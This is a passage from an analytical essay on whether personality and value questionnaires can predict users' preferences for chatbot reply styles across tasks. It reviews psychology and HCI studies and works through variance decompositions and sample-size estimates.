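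The correlations averaged .47 for verbal aggression, .41 for compliance, .28 for whining and .19 for friendly or helpful talk. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. A second child was most aggressive, compared with others, when a peer was friendly. Mischel and Shoda call these if-then patterns: if the situation is A, the person does X, but if it is B, the person does Y.

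The two children illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it, because a correlation across only five situations is very uncertain. The first child's .89 is barely significant, and the second child's was .49. The stronger evidence comes from the averages, which show that the patterns are real but only moderately repeatable. Those averages describe children's behaviour at a camp, which is very different from adults' preferences among chatbot replies.

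Mischel and Shoda found something similar in adults when they reanalysed observations of 63 college students' conscientious behaviour in places such as the classroom, dormitory and library. Students who thought of themselves as consistent did not behave more consistently across situations than other students, but their if-then patterns were much more stable, with a correlation near .5. People who call themselves conscientious on a questionnaire may therefore have in mind a stable pattern that the total score doesn't record.

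Suppose one user rates warm replies two points above brisk ones for family matters and two points below them for work, while another user does the reverse. Averaged across the two topics, neither user prefers warm or brisk replies, so a general question about warmth would not distinguish them, and a developer who relied on it would treat both as indifferent. A trait score would measure the same average even less directly.

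### Values at a given moment

Schwartz defines values as goals that hold across situations, but he also argues that a value affects an action only when the situation makes it relevant. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* reconciles these claims by distinguishing value traits (what matters to a person in general) from value states (what matters to them during a particular act). Someone who ranks benevolence high is especially sensitive to situations that call for it, but is not benevolent on every occasion.

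To measure value states, the researchers contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week. Each time, participants described what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and rated how important nine values had been to them during that activity. They reported 9,416 acts, about 25 per person. The values that were important to a person depended partly on what they were doing.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system for choosing values to emphasise fits this theory fairly well, since it ignores values that the request doesn't involve. But it assumes the person ranks the relevant values in the same order every time. A user who puts achievement first in decisions about work and caring first in decisions about family would get the wrong emphasis for one of the two kinds of decision.

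Researchers who look for correlations between values and actions can also miss a link completely. *Behavioral Signatures of Values* describes an argument by Lönnqvist and colleagues that some actions express one value for some people and the opposite value for others. The two links then cancel out. Similarly, an AI response advising someone to stay near their parents might appeal to one reader because they value tradition and to another because it leaves them free to quit a job they hate.

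### Different values for different contacts

In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested whether the values people express depend on whom they are talking to. Eighteen people uploaded 79 chat histories from apps such as WhatsApp and Discord, each with a different person or group. Software split each history into separate conversations wherever nobody had written for two hours. A language model then rated how strongly the participant expressed each of Schwartz's ten original values in each conversation, from 1 to 5, or marked that there was no evidence. The value profile for each relationship was the average of these ratings, with more weight on revealing conversations.

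The researchers built the profiles from 70 per cent of the conversations and tested them on the rest. They assigned each remaining conversation to the relationship with the most similar profile, and were right 36.8 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent by chance. Accuracy was above chance for 16 of the 18 people. Expressed values differ between relationships, but they also overlap a lot, since almost two-thirds of the conversations were assigned to the wrong relationship.

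Before seeing any results, participants answered questions about these differences, such as whether they showed more achievement towards one contact than another. Their non-neutral answers matched the direction the software had found 71.2 per cent of the time. The questions covered up to ten of the largest differences the software had found for each person, so agreement would probably be lower for a typical difference.

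The cause of the differences is less clear. One participant expressed a lot of achievement in a group devoted to speedrunning (finishing video games as fast as possible) because that was what the group talked about. Another expressed more power and less benevolence in a student project he led than in one where he was an ordinary member. The language model also used the other person's messages as context, so the differences it found may reflect the contacts as well as the participant's own values.

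The results are compatible with people having stable general priorities, since Koo and colleagues don't treat any one profile as a person's true values. The findings matter most for systems that infer a user's values from text instead of using a questionnaire. A profile inferred from someone's work messages could be misleading when that person asks for advice about a parent. But the study concerns the values people express to others, and people may want something different from an assistant. For example, someone who defers to their mother might want an assistant that helps them stand up to her.

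### Three assistant styles on three tasks

*Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) varied both the task and the assistant's personality. Its analysis covers 26 people, 21 of them men and 20 aged 18 to 24. Most were students, many of them in computing. All three assistants ran on GPT-4.1 with different prompts. The extraverted one was energetic and sociable, the conscientious one was structured and careful, and the neutral one had no strong style. They were named after planets and moons, so participants didn't know which personality each had.

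Participants planned a six-day trip to Turkey on a budget of £1,000, chose a phone costing £600 to £800, and evaluated claims about a three-day detox diet. Each person did each task once and used each assistant once. After each task they rated the assistant on measures that included how much they trusted it and how much they would rely on it. The table shows the average trust ratings, apparently on a seven-point scale.

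| Task | Extraverted | Conscientious | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 5.62 | 5.03 | 4.50 |
| Phone | 4.72 | 4.97 | 5.94 |
| Diet claims | 5.12 | 5.53 | 4.58 |

A different assistant ranked first in each task, and participants' comments suggest why. When planning a trip, some liked the extraverted assistant's follow-up questions because they moved the plan forward. When choosing a phone, people wanted quick, specific recommendations, and one complained that the conscientious assistant "kept asking me questions". For the diet claims, people wanted evidence and links to research.

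The averages are very uncertain because each comes from only eight or nine people. The interaction between task and assistant was significant for trust (p = .037) but not quite significant for the overall rating (p = .051). The extraverted assistant averaged 146 words per response and the conscientious one 90, so people may have been reacting partly to length.

The order of the tasks could also explain the pattern. The researchers rotated tasks, assistants and order using a Graeco-Latin square, so each task and each assistant appeared equally often at each point in the session. But in a single square of this size, the three winning combinations must either all go to the same people or all come at the same point in the session. A screenshot in the paper shows the conscientious assistant for travel, then the neutral one for the phone, then the extraverted one for the remaining task. In a square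 with that sequence, all three winning combinations come second. People might have trusted the second assistant most, perhaps because they had got used to the interface but weren't yet tired.

The published test is consistent with this problem. It has two degrees of freedom (the number of independent comparisons), while a full interaction between three tasks and three assistants has four. We would expect two if the researchers used only three of the six possible ways to pair tasks with assistants. If they varied the order within each pairing, they could still rule out the explanation by including order in the analysis.

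Even if order had no effect, the study can't show that any one person's preference changes between tasks, because no participant used two assistants for the same task.

Participants' traits did not reliably predict their behavior. Neither extraversion nor conscientiousness was clearly related to how many messages people sent, how many questions they asked or how long they spent. The closest to a significant result was that extraverts wrote slightly longer messages (p = .085).

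Traits did relate to trust. Abukar and colleagues subtracted each person's standardised conscientiousness score from their standardised extraversion score. The larger this difference, the more the person trusted the extraverted assistant compared with the conscientious one (p = .019). The two assistants had almost the same average trust rating (5.15 and 5.18), so the assistant a person is predicted to trust more switches near the average difference score. This pattern would make a questionnaire useful for choosing between the assistants.

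The effect is equivalent to a correlation of about .47, which would correctly predict which assistant a person trusts more for 66 per cent of people. But the 95 per cent interval runs from about .09 to .74, or from 53 to 76 per cent correct. In a sample this small, only correlations of at least .40 are significant, so the true effect may be much weaker. The same relation was not significant for the overall rating (p = .098). The result is promising but needs a much larger test.

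Participants liked the idea of a flexible assistant and gave high ratings to both choosing a style (6.19) and automatic adaptation (6.08). Learning which personality each assistant had expressed hardly changed which one they preferred.

### Tone and evidence in emergencies

*Tell Me Why, When, and How* (Mathur, Rahman and Desai, 2026) had more participants and a stronger design for comparing situations. Its participants, 140 older Americans with an average age of 66, saw illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant, Robin, helps an older man at home. Robin gives him a routine reminder or an emergency alert, then explains why.

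The researchers varied three things. Robin had one of four personalities: high agreeableness, low agreeableness, high extraversion or low extraversion. Each participant heard only one of these. The explanation cited either something the man had told Robin earlier or current readings from sensors in the home. The situation was either routine or an emergency. Every participant rated all four combinations of evidence and situation, so the same person's ratings can be compared between situations.

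Sensor evidence raised participants' ratings only in emergencies. Their willingness to adopt the assistant rose by 0.55 points on a seven-point scale, and their ratings of trust, likeability, perceived intelligence, reliance and satisfaction with the explanation rose by 0.25 to 0.39 points on five-point scales. For routine reminders, the kind of evidence made no significant difference to any of these ratings.

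Participants rated the agreeable Robin higher than the disagreeable one on six of seven measures. The agreeable version thought a reminder "might be helpful", while the disagreeable one told the man to take the rubbish out now. If we pick one participant from each group at random, the one who heard the agreeable version gives the higher rating about 65 to 69 per cent of the time. Robin's level of extraversion made no significant difference overall, though sensor evidence helped the reserved version more.

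After correcting for the number of outcomes, the researchers found no sign that the effect of personality depended on the situation. The result closest to significance was for willingness to adopt (p = .029 before correction, .204 after). People seemed to want a considerate tone even in an emergency. This is limited evidence that a person's preferences are stable across situations, because each participant heard only one personality and each group had just 35 people. Participants also judged short messages to someone else, and they might want something different in an emergency of their own.

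Mathur and colleagues also measured participants' own agreeableness and extraversion, and used the scores to check that the four groups were similar. The shift towards sensor evidence in emergencies is an average across participants, so a developer could use it to improve everyone's alerts without a questionnaire.

*Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents* (Rahman and Desai, 2026) proposes an assistant that adapts to both the situation and the person. Before each reply, it would choose a role, such as coach or tutor, and how strongly to express a personality, based on the task, its urgency and the user's traits. The paper contains no new data, but it cites an experiment in which people found a voice assistant that changed roles between contexts more enjoyable and likeable than one with a single role.

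The evidence for adapting the assistant to the task is better than the evidence for Rahman and Desai's rules about traits. For instance, they suggest making the assistant less extraverted for introverted users, but in Eder and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 people, introverts were less satisfied with the introverted assistant than extraverts were.

PRISM has larger-scale evidence on how one person's preferences vary, although its conversations were not sorted into everyday tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weights on most features vary at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. If they are right, at least half of the differences in taste that appear within a conversation don't carry over to the same person's next one. The task may not be the cause, because a person's conversations also differ in other ways.

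### How much a general score could explain

Dividing the variation in preferences into parts shows what this means for an inventory. Let d(i,t) be how much more person i likes a warm reply than a brisk one in task t:

d(i,t) = m + h(t) + g(i) + k(i,t) + e

Here m is the average lead of the warm reply, and h(t) is how much that lead changes with task t for everyone. The term g(i) is how much person i likes warmth in general, compared with other people. The term k(i,t) is person i's extra liking for warmth in task t, and e covers everything else, including the particular wording and momentary noise.

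As an invented example, suppose h accounts for 20 per cent of the variation, g for 10, k for 20 and e for 50. Together, g and k make up the 30 per cent that is specific to the person, and the 20 points from k change with the task.

A trait score is the same in every task, and each person's k averages zero across tasks because g already contains that person's average. The score therefore can't correlate with k. Even if it measures g perfectly, it can explain only the 10 per cent of the variation that is due to g.

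The next table converts the shares into how often a guess about which reply a person prefers would be correct. The conversion assumes normal distributions and replies that are equally popular overall.

| What the developer knows | Variation explained | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| The person's general taste, perfectly | 10% | 60% |
| The average preference in each task | 20% | 65% |
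| Both of these | 30% | 68% |
| Also the person's own taste in each task | 50% | 75% |

With these shares, knowing the task is more useful than knowing the person's general taste, and a developer can learn the task averages from other users. A real trait score would do much worse than a perfect one. If agreeableness correlated .3 with general taste for warmth, it would correlate only .3 × √.10 ≈ .09 with the preference in a single task, and guesses based on it would be correct 53 per cent of the time.

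If people's tastes hardly changed between tasks, k would be near zero and a general score could in principle explain the whole 30 per cent. Psychological evidence suggests that behaviour changes more than that between situations, but tastes may not change with it. For example, someone who is talkative at parties and silent in meetings might want short answers from an assistant for every task.

### Combining traits with the task

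A supporter of inventories can reply that a developer doesn't have to use a score the same way in every task. The preference equation could have a separate table W(t) for each kind of task instead of the single table W. The scores could then explain part of k as well as g, which would raise the limit from 10 to 30 per cent.

This is a good reply, and some evidence supports it. Fleeson found that people differ in how strongly their extraversion responds to cues such as the time of day and the number of people around them. If traits are linked to such sensitivities, they might also predict which users' preferences change most between tasks. The conflicting results on extraverted assistants would also fit if extraversion was linked to preference in opposite directions in Castiello and colleagues' friendly chats and Eder and colleagues' debates, in which case averaging over both tasks would hide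 both links.

A separate W(t) still gives the same prediction for any two people with the same scores. If one of them wants warmth only at work and the other only at home, no set of weights can predict both correctly. The if-then patterns at the summer camp suggest that such people exist, but they don't show how common they are.

Learning the weights would also take much more data. Five traits and six features of a response require 30 weights, and learning them separately for ten kinds of task raises that to 300. The researchers would need people who had filled in an inventory and then chosen between the same kinds of responses, such as warm and brisk ones, in several tasks. Each person would have to judge at least two different pairs in each task so that the researchers could tell a stable taste for warmth in that task from a reaction to one reply.

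This design would also reveal the real shares. With the invented shares, 80 points of variation remain after subtracting the task averages. A person's preferences in two pairs from the same task would correlate 30/80 = .375, because they share g and k. Preferences in two pairs from different tasks would correlate 10/80 = .125, because they share only g. The gap between the two correlations shows how much of the person's taste depends on the task.

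The number of people required depends on how much the trait's link changes. Suppose agreeableness correlates .2 with the preference for warmth in one task and zero in another, and people make one comparison in each. Subtracting one preference from the other gives a number that correlates with agreeableness at

(.2 − 0) / √(2 × (1 − .125)) ≈ .15

Detecting that with 80 per cent power takes about 340 people, compared with 194 to detect the correlation of .2 by itself. If the correlation reversed, from .2 to −.2, about 84 people would be enough. The figures of 340 and 84 are for one trait, one feature and two tasks, so a study that searched all 300 weights would need far more people.

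A developer could also ask users what they want in each kind of task, or infer it from their choices in those tasks. Either method would measure g and k together, including the if-then patterns that differ between people with identical trait scores. Asking about ten kinds of task takes longer than asking one general question, but the shortest Big Five questionnaires also have about ten questions.
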